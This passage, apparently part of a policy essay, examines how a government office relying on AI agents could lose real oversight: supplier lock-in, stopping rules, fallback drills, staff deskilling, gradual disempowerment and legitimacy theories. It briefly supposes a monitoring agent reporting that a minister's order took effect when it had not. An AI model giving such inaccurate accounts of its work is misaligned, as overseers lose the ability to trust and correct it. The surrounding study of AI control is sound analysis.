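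Besides being able to act faster, the supplier has much less to lose from a shutdown than parliament does. The supplier would lose one customer, while parliament's own voters would go unpaid, so parliament's threat to stop the system isn't very convincing. Suppose the contract costs €5 million a year and the supplier asks for €10 million at renewal. The office's decisions cover about €24 million in payments every day, so a minister with no fallback would probably pay the extra €5 million rather than risk a stop. For the same reason, the supplier could refuse to let an auditor test its model, and it might never need to mention withdrawal.

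The supplier can't lawfully set the income limit or grant anyone a benefit. A court can order it to honour its contract, the state can legislate to take over an essential service, and a company that left claimants without money would struggle to win public work again. These are strong deterrents against a deliberate threat, but they offer less protection if a supplier goes bankrupt or has to withdraw a model in a hurry, because they take longer than many tenants can go without money for rent.

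Horizon supports only part of this argument, because the problem there has been the cost of leaving Fujitsu, not a threat by Fujitsu to leave. The bodies that investigate a supplier can also depend on it. British police forces working on the Post Office scandal share information over a network that Fujitsu staff manage, and the Home Office extended the contract after the police announced their investigation. The officer in charge said the arrangement "complicates matters", according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu police contract ‘complicates’ Post Office investigation*.

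An agency can protect itself best before it signs the contract. The supplier should have to give more notice before withdrawing than the agency needs to switch suppliers. The agency could also secure the right to run the last working version on government servers, or have a second supplier continuously handle some real claims. An amendment to the Horizon contract added a process for giving the Post Office access to some of Fujitsu's intellectual property, to help it modernise the system and leave. An agency can request such access much more easily while several companies are still competing for the work.

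### When is stopping better than carrying on?

Suppose a fault makes 4,000 of the benefits office's 40,000 daily decisions wrong. That would be easy to detect, since a random sample of 720 files would contain about 72 errors. Whether to stop depends on three quantities:

- W, the harm that one wrong decision does;
- D, the harm that one delayed decision does;
- F, the office's fallback capacity, in decisions a day.

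If the office carries on, the day's harm is 4,000 × W. If it stops, the fallback handles F decisions and the other 40,000 − F have to wait, so the harm is (40,000 − F) × D. Stopping is therefore better when:

4,000 × W > (40,000 − F) × D

Dividing both sides by 4,000 × D gives the stopping rule:

W / D > (40,000 − F) / 4,000

Without a fallback, stopping the system is better only if a wrong decision does more than ten times the harm of a delayed one. With a fallback that can handle 32,000 decisions, stopping is better if a wrong decision does twice the harm of a delayed one.

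The formula assumes that every fallback decision is correct. If the fallback gets a share e of its decisions wrong, it adds e × F errors, and the threshold rises to (40,000 − F) / (4,000 − e × F). The table shows this threshold, which is how many times worse than a delay a wrong decision must be to justify a shutdown.

| Fallback capacity | Fallback always correct | Fallback 5% wrong | Fallback 10% wrong |
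| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 720 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 32,000 | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |

The last column stays at 10 because the fallback in that case is as unreliable as the faulty system. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't strengthen the case for stopping the system if they made as many mistakes per file as it does. The invented office, with its 20 reviewers, is roughly at the row for 720. To reach 32,000, it would need almost 900 reviewers or a simpler program that could handle most claims.

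People will disagree about how much worse a wrong decision is than a delay, but waiting time offers a rough measure. In the earlier example, a first appeal took 60 working days. If harm grows in proportion to the time a claimant goes without money, a wrong decision is as bad as a delay of 60 working days. An office with no fallback should therefore stop the system if it expects the average delay to be less than six working days, and an office that can handle 32,000 decisions should stop it if it expects less than 30. Most people with wrong decisions never appeal, so the harm is probably greater and a longer stop could be worthwhile.

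Delays continue after the system restarts. Suppose an office receives 40,000 claims a day and can decide only 8,000 of them without the system. A five-day shutdown creates a backlog of 160,000 claims. If the repaired system can decide 50,000 claims a day, the backlog shrinks by 10,000 a day and takes 16 days to clear. Anyone deciding whether to shut the system down should count those 16 days too.

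### Stopping in stages

The office can often avoid most of this delay by stopping only the decisions that the fault affects. Suppose all 4,000 errors fall among 10,000 people with irregular wages. If the agents stop deciding those people's claims but keep deciding the rest, the threshold is (10,000 − F) / 4,000. Even with no fallback, it falls from 10 to 2.5. With a fallback capacity of 8,000, it is 0.5, so stopping would be better even if a delay did nearly twice as much harm as a wrong decision.

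The misread payslips are an even easier case, because they come from a group of about 200 claims a day, which would give the 20 reviewers 36 minutes for each claim. If the office knew which claims were in that group, it could move them all from the agents to the reviewers without making anyone wait.

When the office doesn't know which agent is causing the errors, it could begin by suspending whatever does the most harm to claimants, such as automatic holds and reductions, while continuing to pay approved claims. It could then return the agent it suspects to its previous version. If the errors continued, it could halt all new decisions and pay existing claimants the same amount as last month. That last step needs only a very simple program, and the amount will usually be right for people whose circumstances haven't changed. Some people would get too much, which the office could recover later.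 New claimants would get nothing from this step, so the reviewers should spend their time on them.

It makes sense to let junior staff order the narrow stops. Wrongly suspending holds for an hour does the office little harm, while a caseworker who sees a pattern may lose a day waiting for the minister. A total stop should require a senior person's approval, unless the office has agreed on an automatic trigger, as the CME had. Someone who doesn't have to meet the office's processing targets should approve any restart.

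### Rehearsals and expiry dates

Fallback capacity on paper is only an estimate, and the real capacity tends to shrink as an office comes to rely on its agents. The South Korean data centre held fire drills, but they lasted about ten minutes, according to 김. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state utility, runs a much more realistic drill. It cuts the power to its own headquarters without warning to see whether its recovery site takes over within a target of four hours. The utility told the National AI Strategy Committee that such drills interrupt services, so they happen only if the organisation's head is determined to hold them. The government has since decided to require agencies that have disaster-recovery systems to hold a realistic drill at least once a year.

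The benefits office could take a tenth of its claims away from the agents for one day, without telling staff beforehand. The managers would learn how long it takes from the order until the last agent stops, how many claims people can decide, and how many of those decisions are wrong. They would also find any half-completed payments. With 20 reviewers, at least 3,280 of the 4,000 claimants would wait an extra day. The office should exclude urgent cases, but the delay would do far less harm than discovering during a failure that the fallback doesn't work.

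A legislature can also set an expiry date for the system's legal authority, for example after two years. Supporters then have to explain why the system should continue and win a majority to renew it, instead of critics needing a majority to end it.

The repeated extensions of Horizon show why setting an end date isn't enough. When Fujitsu's contract was close to expiring, the Post Office had no replacement ready, so it extended the contract. A legislature would surely do the same. It should require proof of a working fallback long before the end date, perhaps through a full rehearsal a year ahead. The penalty for failing the rehearsal should be one the legislature would be willing to impose. For example, the agents could lose the authority to refuse or reduce claims but still be allowed to approve them.

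Permissions can expire too, on a much shorter cycle. The fraud agent's power to request holds could end every evening unless a named official renewed it. If the official forgot, claims would go through without holds, which is an acceptable risk for a day. Doing the same with the payment agent would be dangerous, because a forgotten renewal would leave everyone without money. If its permission lapsed, that agent could instead be limited to repeating last month's payments until someone renewed it.

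## How does dependence turn oversight into a formality?

A minister can keep every legal power over an AI system and still lose control of it. Her right to reject its recommendations becomes a formality once nobody on her staff can tell whether they are wrong, or once rejecting them would leave thousands of people unpaid. The result is nominal oversight, which exists in law or procedure but can no longer change what the system does.

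Researchers have documented parts of this process in factories, hospitals and older government software. No known study has followed a public office that uses AI agents through the whole process, so the full sequence is a prediction.

### Amateurs in charge of experts

The German sociologist Max Weber described much of the problem in *Economy and Society*, left unfinished at his death in 1920. He thought a political "master", whether a king, a parliament or the voters, is always a "dilettante facing the expert" when dealing with trained officials. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, but his officials dismissed them as an amateur's passing ideas and ignored them.

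Weber wrote that officials add to this advantage by keeping what they know secret, and that they resist parliamentary investigations because an ill-informed parliament is weak. An absolute monarch was in one way worse off than a constitutional king, because he got all his information from the officials themselves, while the constitutional king could also learn from public criticism of them.

Weber also claimed that a fully developed bureaucracy is among the hardest social structures to destroy. Its work depends on training, specialisation and habit, so if it stops, the people it governs can't improvise a replacement and chaos follows.

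Weber argued that being indispensable doesn't put a group in charge. Economies built on slavery couldn't run without slaves, who had no power in them. A bureaucracy will also work for almost anyone who controls its top posts, so an occupying army only has to replace the senior officials. A government might likewise be unable to do without its AI agents and still direct them. If the benefits minister can raise the fraud threshold and confirm for herself that fewer claims go on hold, she has real control over the system even though she can't switch it off.

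In Weber's account, rulers protected themselves by putting experts on councils to check one another, and by replacing difficult officials with others waiting for promotion. A benefits office that buys all its expertise from one company has no other experts to check that company's work or take its place.

### What operators forget

Weber's officials stayed expert because they did the work every day. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, considered what happens to experts when a machine does the work and they only watch it. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

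Engineers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. Bainbridge argued that people get worse at taking over because they no longer practise. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, but after a long time spent only watching, they may overshoot and have to correct, as an inexperienced operator does. A takeover usually happens when something has already gone wrong, so it needs more skill than normal running.

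Watching is difficult too. In the studies Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can copy a number without thinking about it. The machine can also mask a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

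Her most worrying point is that later supervisors of an automated plant won't have the skills to step in. The first supervisors have those skills because they used to run the plant by hand.

The benefits office could lose its expertise through staff turnover even if no individual forgot anything. Suppose all 20 reviewers used to decide claims themselves, 15% of them leave each year, and their replacements have only ever checked the agents' work. The office would still have 20 reviewers, but only about nine of the originals would remain after five years and about four after ten.

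Bainbridge's remedy was regular practice, such as a short period of manual control in every shift. Each of the office's reviewers has six hours a day for files and could spend one of them deciding claims from scratch, without seeing the agents' results. That would reduce the number of proper checks from 720 a day to 600, although comparing the reviewers' decisions with the agents' would also reveal some errors. The better the agents perform, the harder it will be to justify this hour in the budget. Bainbridge thought it ironic that the systems that least often need people to intervene may require the most spending on training those people.

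Her argument applies only partly to office work. A plant operator may have minutes to act, while a caseworker can usually take a day over a file, so quick reactions matter much less. But the caseworker still needs to be able to recognize a wrong file.

### Skill loss among doctors

More direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced AI software for spotting these growths. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after.

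*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted procedures (226 of 795) before the software arrived and 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. That is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding one were still 31% lower.

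Nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so the review warns that the season, a change in the mix of patients or a longer trend might explain the fall. The Hospitalist reports that once the centres had the software, chance determined which procedures used it. Doctors therefore couldn't have made the unassisted results look worse by saving the software for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, but the two periods could still have differed in other ways.

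The fall was steeper in centres that had started with higher detection rates. This surprised the researchers, who took it as a sign that exposure to AI can affect even highly skilled doctors. Chance could also explain the pattern, because a centre whose rate is unusually high in one three-month period partly by luck will tend to have a lower rate in the next, with or without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advised against concluding that AI alone caused the decline in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

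The review found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss. Beginners might even gain skill from using the software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with it performed better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

The Polish study makes it plausible that people can get worse at unaided work within months, but it doesn't show how much worse caseworkers would get. They might lose less skill than the doctors, because comparing a payslip with a figure is easier than noticing a small growth in a moving image, or more, because they might never decide a claim unaided, while the doctors still did many procedures without the software. Three months also seems too short for experienced people to forget much. The doctors may just have got used to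 looking less hard, which would probably be easier to reverse than lost skill.

### From a better tool to a costly refusal

Skill loss is part of a longer sequence in which an office gradually becomes unable to refuse what its system recommends.

| Step | In the benefits office | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system outperforms staff | The agents make fewer errors per file than caseworkers | Good for some prediction tasks; conjecture for a collective of agents |
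| Staff and budgets shrink | The office stops replacing caseworkers who leave | Robodebt cut out the employees who checked figures; conjecture as a general rule |
| Knowledge moves to the supplier | Only the supplier's engineers know how the intake agent reads payslips | Some from older software such as Horizon; conjecture for AI agents |
| Overseers rely on the system's own account | The monitoring agent writes the minister's briefing | Good for human agencies; conjecture for AI agents |
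| Refusing its advice becomes costly | Saying no requires a written case, extra staff and a delay | Good for individual cases; conjecture for whole policies |

The sequence can begin even if the system is no better than the staff. Randomised trials suggested that the colonoscopy software would help doctors find more growths, but later studies of everyday practice have questioned this, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, the report of a Norwegian trial. A benefits office could similarly let its staff lose skills by relying on a tool that is barely better than they are, if its managers believe the tool helps.

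Cuts may even come before the software works. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people expect a machine to take over a task, so employers stop training staff for it and workers stop learning it, which makes the machine more necessary. The argument is about the whole economy, and the paper offers no measurements to support it. In a single office, a manager who expects AI agents next year would probably not start a two-year course for caseworkers now.

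The overseers are in a similar position to Weber's absolute monarch, or to Australia's ombudsman investigating Robodebt. With 40,000 decisions a day, somebody also has to summarise what the agents do, and another agent would be the cheapest choice. Kulveit and colleagues expect that human review of AI decisions may come to depend on AI.

Some agencies already make it harder to reject a system's advice in individual cases, as Allegheny County does with its rules for overriding its child-welfare tool. A minister might face political pressure to accept the advice. If she rejected it and the result was bad, she would take the blame alone, whereas she could share the blame for following bad advice with everyone else who trusted the system. This is a guess about how ministers would reason.

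The five steps aren't independent, because an office that has lost its caseworkers is more likely to need the supplier's explanations. The chance of all five happening is therefore higher than the roughly 17% it would be if each step had an independent 70% chance. An office can also start halfway through. A new agency that launches with agents and never hires caseworkers lacks their skills from the start and has nobody who would notice.

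### The price of leaving a supplier

"Lock-in" means that a choice has become hard to reverse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that lock-in often comes less from better technology than from money already spent, office routines and the need to fit in with everyone else.

Suppose a rival company offers to run the benefits office's agents for €5 million a year, but moving would cost €12 million for testing, retraining and running both systems at once. Over a four-year contract, that adds €3 million a year to the rival's price, so the current supplier can charge up to €8 million a year before leaving becomes cheaper. More generally, if moving costs S and the contract lasts T years, the supplier can charge up to S/T a year more than its rival. It could also keep its price the same and make repairs more slowly.

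S tends to grow because each year the office adds exceptions and connections that work only with the current product, and loses some of the people who know why they exist. The office can keep S down by owning its instructions, its records and a set of test claims with known answers. A rival could then show fairly quickly whether its agents get those claims right.

A government can also require a common format for case records before any agency signs a contract. One of Jedlička's examples is the British railway "gauge war", a dispute over track width that Parliament settled by law in 1846. A common format would lock every agency into that format, but agencies could change companies more easily.

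### If the state no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about whole states. Elections give citizens explicit control over the state, but the state also responds to citizens because it needs their taxes, work and willingness to obey without constant force. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than elections. For example, states that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services.

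They contrast this with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Such a state needs less from its citizens, so it can give them less attention. People who pay no taxes tend to participate less in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal.

AI could put many more states in this position. If AI systems produced most of what an economy makes, taxes on their profits could replace taxes on wages. If agents also ran the government's offices, the state would depend less on its employees. Elections would continue, but politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Sharing the wealth would help support people, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would also give the state economic power over the citizens it pays. Nearly everyone might then depend on something like the invented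 benefits office, and few would have any leverage over it.

An office whose staff have forgotten how to decide claims can't supervise its AI agents well. By this argument, a state that doesn't need its citizens also has less reason to make the office try.

The comparison with rentier states is suggestive, but Kulveit and colleagues use it only as an illustration and do not test it. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy. It was a democracy before it found the oil and still taxes its people heavily, so it is only a partial counterexample, but it suggests that established institutions can survive a windfall. Pensioners are another difficult case for the theory, because governments court them for their votes even though they cannot strike.

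Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners keep their vote because states have needed the population as a whole. The disagreement is about whether voting rights can outlast the state's need for the voters. Historical evidence can't settle this, because no state has yet been able to do without its people.

### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out much of what people do when a technology threatens them. People interpret what is happening, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, unions in creative industries have gone on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals,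 who may be better placed to organise. Because countries have different laws and institutions, he also doubts that people would lose power everywhere in the same way.

He thinks the upheaval might even come before the technology. In what he calls a "social singularity", people expect a decisive advance in AI and act as if it were already under way. Their reaction then speeds up, redirects or stops its development.

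The objection about feedback is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether states, markets and culture could correct one another. They argue that a correction may only move the problem elsewhere, as when redistribution gives the state more power over its citizens. Jedlička's historical examples are also mixed evidence, since he acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a brief direct effect. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order.

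His critique is strongest against the claim that the loss of human influence would be worldwide and permanent. It is less reassuring about a loss within a single office, because people need to see a problem before they can organise against it. Protesters quickly overturned the British exam grades, which everyone had received at once, but Robodebt lasted for years. It is even harder to protest when supervisors slowly lose the ability to check a benefits system.

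### Is this dependence new?

A sceptic could say that governments already depend on systems they can't replace. Weber argued this about human bureaucracies a century ago, and the Post Office still runs Horizon. AI agents might even reduce this dependence by reading old code and helping an agency replace software that none of its current staff understand.

Dependence alone doesn't prove a loss of control, as the sceptic says and Weber also argued. But in a human bureaucracy, many people hold the knowledge, and a minister can question them, move them or rehire them after they leave. Older software often left difficult cases to such staff. If AI agents take over those cases too, the office may lose the last people who know how to decide a claim.

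Comparing the same office before and after it adopts agents shows how its dependence has changed. If its staff could decide 8,000 claims a day when the old software failed, but can decide only 720 when the agents fail, the office has become much more dependent, even if it already relied heavily on the old software.

### Signs that oversight has become nominal

Oversight can become a formality without any change in the law, so an outsider can't detect it by reading the law. The easiest number to collect is the override rate, the share of the system's decisions that reviewers change. But a low rate may mean either that reviewers defer too readily to the system, which is called automation bias, or that the system is nearly always right.

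Suppose e is the share of decisions that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and f is the share of correct decisions that they wrongly change. Then:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Very different offices can have the same rate. These two invented ones each review 10,000 decisions:

| | Office A | Office B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong decisions before review | 100 | 1,000 |
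| Errors that reviewers correct | 90 | 100 |
| Correct decisions that they wrongly change | 10 | 0 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 900 |

An auditor needs to know c to tell the offices apart. The auditor could estimate c by adding test files with known mistakes and made-up claimants to the reviewers' queue, then counting how many mistakes the reviewers find. Out of 200 mistakes, reviewers should find about 180 in Office A and about 20 in Office B.

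Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a machine's failures would make operators stop trusting it, so the auditor shouldn't use too many test files. The benefits office's 20 reviewers check about 43,000 files in 60 working days. If the auditor spread 200 test files over that period, fewer than one file in 200 would be a test.

Other signs are slower to measure, but they reveal more about whether the office could refuse or replace the system.

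| Sign | What to measure | Warning | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tested fallback capacity | Decisions made without the agents in the latest unannounced rehearsal, and their error rate | It no longer covers urgent claims | Managers may choose a quiet day |
| Time to change supplier | Months until a second supplier passes the test claims and handles some real ones | It is longer than the notice the current supplier must give | Without a trial, the figure is only an estimate |
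| Recommendations refused | Advice on rules and thresholds that officials reject or amend | They refuse nothing for a year and have no analysis of their own | The advice may have been good |
| Orders that take effect | Time from an order to a change in actual decisions | A sample of cases shows no change | Something else may have caused the change |

The tested fallback capacity also gives the office a realistic figure for the stopping rule, which otherwise relies on an estimate.

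A refusal means little unless officials had a practical alternative. If the supplier recommends lowering the fraud threshold and the minister says no, the auditor should check whether her staff could have analysed the proposal themselves and whether the threshold stayed the same. Frederick the Great refused to accept serfdom, but his officials carried on as before. If the minister orders the office to stop holding payments below €100, the auditor could check a random sample of 200 such payments a week later. If 30 are still on hold, her order hasn't worked, even if the monitoring agent reports that it has.

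For whole countries, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how complex legislation is, how much AI contributes to law and policy, and how well democratic procedures still influence outcomes. These measures would be useful but harder to interpret, because laws were complex long before AI.

The government could also bar an office that fails its fallback rehearsal from giving its agents any new work until it passes. This would not affect existing claimants' payments, and managers who want to automate more would have a reason to keep training caseworkers.

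## Would a competent AI government still need democratic control?

Suppose caseworkers at the invented benefits office got 3% of decisions wrong and its AI agents get only 1% wrong, which means 800 fewer mistakes every working day. The office would still need democratic control, because an error rate measures how well the agents apply the rules, not whether the rules are acceptable. Agents that follow orders this well also give a lot of power to whoever writes the orders.

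No country has a government like this, so the debate is philosophical and legal, and much of the legal argument concerns American presidents.

### Judging a government by its results

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the legal philosopher John Danaher describes legitimacy as the property that a coercive decision-making process needs to exercise authority rightfully. On an outcome-based account, a process's legitimacy depends entirely on its consequences. On a procedural account, legitimacy comes from the process itself, for example from whether the people affected can understand and contribute to it.

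The American philosopher Richard Arneson judges political power purely by its outcomes. He thinks nobody has a basic moral right to a share of it. In his view, giving someone power over others is right only if it leads to better results over time than any feasible alternative, and this applies to democracy too.

Jason Brennan reaches a similar position in *Against Democracy* (2016). If jurors convicted a man without listening to the evidence, the state would wrong him by enforcing their verdict. Brennan argues that people likewise have a right not to have an incompetent body impose important political decisions on them. He uses this "competence principle" to defend epistocracy, in which people who know more get more political power. The principle extends easily to software. If the warehouse worker has a right to a competent decision, he has a reason to prefer the agents to the caseworkers.

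David Estlund set out the argument for epistocracy in order to reject it. In Danaher's summary, the argument assumes that there are correct outcomes by which to judge political decisions, and that some people are better at finding them. Decisions are then more likely to be legitimate if those people make them. Danaher adds that the group need only be better at one limited set of decisions, as the agents are at benefit claims. Estlund replies that being right doesn't make anyone the boss. A doctor may know what you should eat, but she can't force you to eat it. This reply is less convincing for benefit claims, because somebody has to decide them, and it seems odd to insist on the person who makes more mistakes.

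The argument's first assumption is harder to defend. Anyone can check a recorded income against a payslip. But suppose one fraud threshold holds 1,000 claims a day and finds 50 overpayments, while a stricter one holds 400 and finds 35. The first finds 15 more overpayments and makes 585 more honest claimants wait. The agents could apply either threshold without error. Arneson could say that one threshold is morally better, but the agents' skill at reading payslips is no evidence that they know which.

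His test also favours democracy more than it might seem to, because it measures results over time. Suppose a bad update raises the error rate to 10%, so that the office makes 2,800 more mistakes a day than the caseworkers did. If voters, a court or an auditor can force a repair within 20 working days, the update causes 56,000 extra mistakes, which take 70 days of normal running to offset. If nobody can force a repair and it takes a year of 250 working days, the update causes 700,000 extra mistakes, which take three and a half years to offset. Someone who cares only about results should therefore want outsiders to be able to correct the system, even if they would be worse at deciding claims.

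### Understanding and taking part

Danaher calls a system of government an "algocracy" if algorithms collect and organise the information behind its decisions, and so shape and limit how people take part. He uses the word neutrally and doesn't mean that computers have seized power. He thinks the risk that such a system works in ways no human can understand is at least as serious as the common worry that it gathers people's data in secret. Officials may then be in no position to reject the system's advice, even if they have the power to.

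He prefers an account of legitimacy that counts both outcomes and procedure, because relying on either alone has odd results. If only outcomes mattered, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. A process that plainly led to bad decisions would be fine on a purely procedural account, as long as everyone had a respectful hearing. He concludes pessimistically that giving up algorithms would sacrifice real benefits, and he doubts that any way of keeping people involved will work well enough.

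His objection applies more to the benefits office's fraud agent than to its eligibility agent. The eligibility agent applies an income rule that parliament passed, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The fraud agent may rely on a pattern that nobody can put into words, so claimants can't argue that the pattern is unfair and members of parliament can't debate it. This would be wrong even if the agent were nearly always accurate. The office could avoid much of the problem by limiting the fraud agent to reasons that a person can state, although it might then find less fraud.

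The loss of participation is easier to exaggerate. Claimants could supply evidence and appeal, but they never decided their own awards. They took part mainly by electing the people who made the rules, and they can keep doing so as long as elected people still make the rules.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of the public's rights and of the duties that rulers owe. He argues that algorithms don't seem to be subject to those duties in the relevant sense, so opponents of algocracy need a new argument. This may be a good objection to a theory about a country that software rules by itself. But the benefits office has a minister and an agency that owe claimants reasons, and they keep that duty when they hand the work to software that can't have duties.

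### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit understands freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in your choices. On this view, a slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases still isn't free, because he depends on the master's goodwill, which could end at any time.

A state interferes with people all the time. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argues that the state doesn't dominate people if they share equally in controlling it, and if their control is strong enough to make a difference and doesn't depend on the rulers' goodwill. Someone who loses under such a system can put the loss down to bad luck, without suspecting a hostile will working against people like her.

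A very low error rate doesn't satisfy these conditions. If the minister can rewrite the fraud agent's instructions overnight and nobody can stop him, claimants get correct payments only as long as he wants them to. He dominates them even if he treats them well, and because he is a person, we don't need to settle whether software could dominate anyone. A court that can restore the old instructions and a parliament that can remove him would help the claimants.

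Pettit's standard is very demanding, because any state able to pay benefits can also withhold them. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, declines to adopt it, saying that eliminating the possibility of domination is neither achievable nor desirable. Lazar looks instead at the risk of wrongful interference. By that measure, the agents seem to make claimants freer by cutting the error rate from 3% to 1%, provided the risk of deliberate abuse hasn't gone up.

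### Explaining power to the people who grant it

Lazar has other objections to a competent but unexplained government. He defines power as being able to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. Even well-used power threatens equality and collective self-government, so he asks what the power is for, how its holders use it, and who gave them the right. We can learn something about the first question from the office's error rate, but very little about the other two.

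Citizens must be able to find out how decisions are made and on whose authority. Lazar illustrates this with a town that uses a computer to pick 100 special litter constables in secret and keeps no record of whom it chose. One of them tells you to pick up some litter. She was chosen, but she can't prove it. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give her authority and failed.

He thinks the powerful owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, not only to the person whose case it is. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to learn which rules and evidence the system uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a tiny change in the data would reverse the result, and which people made the choices behind the system. The powerful needn't explain every decision or the model's mathematics.

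An engineer at the supplier might decide how large a gap between two income figures counts as medium risk, because the software needs some number. Even if the number works well and the error rate falls, something would still be wrong by Lazar's standard, since contractors have no authority to adapt the law while putting it into code. Every citizen would have grounds for complaint, including those who will never claim a benefit. The minister could easily repair this fault by examining the number, adopting or changing it in public, and answering for it.

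Lazar also considers someone who makes every decision by horoscope and does very well through luck. She is less in charge of her life than someone who makes the same choices and understands them. A parliament that passed whatever income rules the agents recommended, without knowing why, would similarly be less in charge than one that passed the same rules and understood them.

One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would take the medicine that works best, even if nobody knew how it worked. Lazar replies that medicine has controlled trials, doctors we have reason to trust, and interests that doctors and patients share. Governments often lack all three. This reply is weaker for the intake agent, because an auditor can check its figures. But a benefits agency saves money when it wrongly refuses a claim, so its interests differ from the claimant's, and accurate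 figures alone don't give claimants reason to trust it as patients trust a good doctor.

### Caseworkers fail these tests too

Defenders of the agents can fairly say that ordinary administration never met these standards either. Few claimants understand the rules they live under. A caseworker may not know why one applicant seemed dishonest to her, and a claimant who annoys her may wait longer.

Lazar thinks the comparison with human minds leaves out what an institution has to explain. An office can show which procedure its staff followed and what evidence they used without analysing their private motives. That is true, but software can also keep such records, and often better ones. It would be fairer to compare an office run by people with one run by software, as each might work in practice.

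| Test | Caseworkers, 3% wrong | Agents, 1% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Results | 1,200 wrong decisions a day | 400 wrong decisions a day |
| Known rules | A published manual, but habits differ from desk to desk | The same rule for everyone, but outsiders see it only if the office publishes the instructions and thresholds |
| Reasons | A person can give some, though they may be an excuse | Good for a fixed income rule, poor for patterns that the fraud agent found |
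| Protection from one person's will | Weak against one's own caseworker, stronger against the minister | Strong against a caseworker, weak against whoever controls the instructions |

A claimant with a hostile caseworker might be much freer under the agents, so caseworkers are not clearly better. The biggest change is that power becomes more concentrated. Lazar observes that the head of the company behind COMPAS, the tool used in sentencing Eric Loomis, could affect cases in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to use a different idea of fairness. Previously, a person could do that only through legislatures and courts.

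### Who commands the system?

When Eisenhower won the presidency in 1952, Harry Truman joked that the general would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) retells the story to explain why AI could change the presidency. American lawyers have long argued over the theory of the unitary executive, which holds that all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore control everyone who uses it. Rozenshtein points out that no president could do this in practice, because one person can't supervise nearly three million employees.

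AI could supervise the government on a president's behalf. Rozenshtein describes a "cognitive proxy", a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts that would check every government memo against the president's likely wishes. A president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 issues, but the model could produce his "opinion" on others, such as organic food labels or rural broadband. Rozenshtein reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration body, had already used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. That task is much narrower than supervising the government, which remains Rozenshtein's forecast.

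*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) explains that replacing government employees with AI agents would remove a check on unlawful action. Officials have their own consciences and can face prosecution under a later president, so some refuse unlawful orders. Others expose wrongdoing, as people inside the government did with the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. An AI agent has no comparable conscience or career at stake unless someone designs a substitute, and a government would build its agents to keep secrets. Agents could also carry out an order before a court had time to forbid it.

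Suppose a minister wants to delay payments just before an election in districts that vote for the opposition. If caseworkers handle the payments, he needs about 300 people to carry out the order. If each has an independent 1% chance of telling a journalist, the chance that at least one does is 95%. If AI agents handle the payments and he needs only three engineers to change the agents' instructions, that chance is 3%.

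Real officials don't act independently of one another, since fear can keep a whole office quiet. They also obey many orders they shouldn't. Lawyers warned against both Robodebt and the Dutch tax authority's treatment of parents, but their warnings stopped neither. Officials can also frustrate good policies, as Frederick the Great found with serfdom. Still, even an unreliable check deters a minister somewhat, because the minister can't know in advance who will talk.

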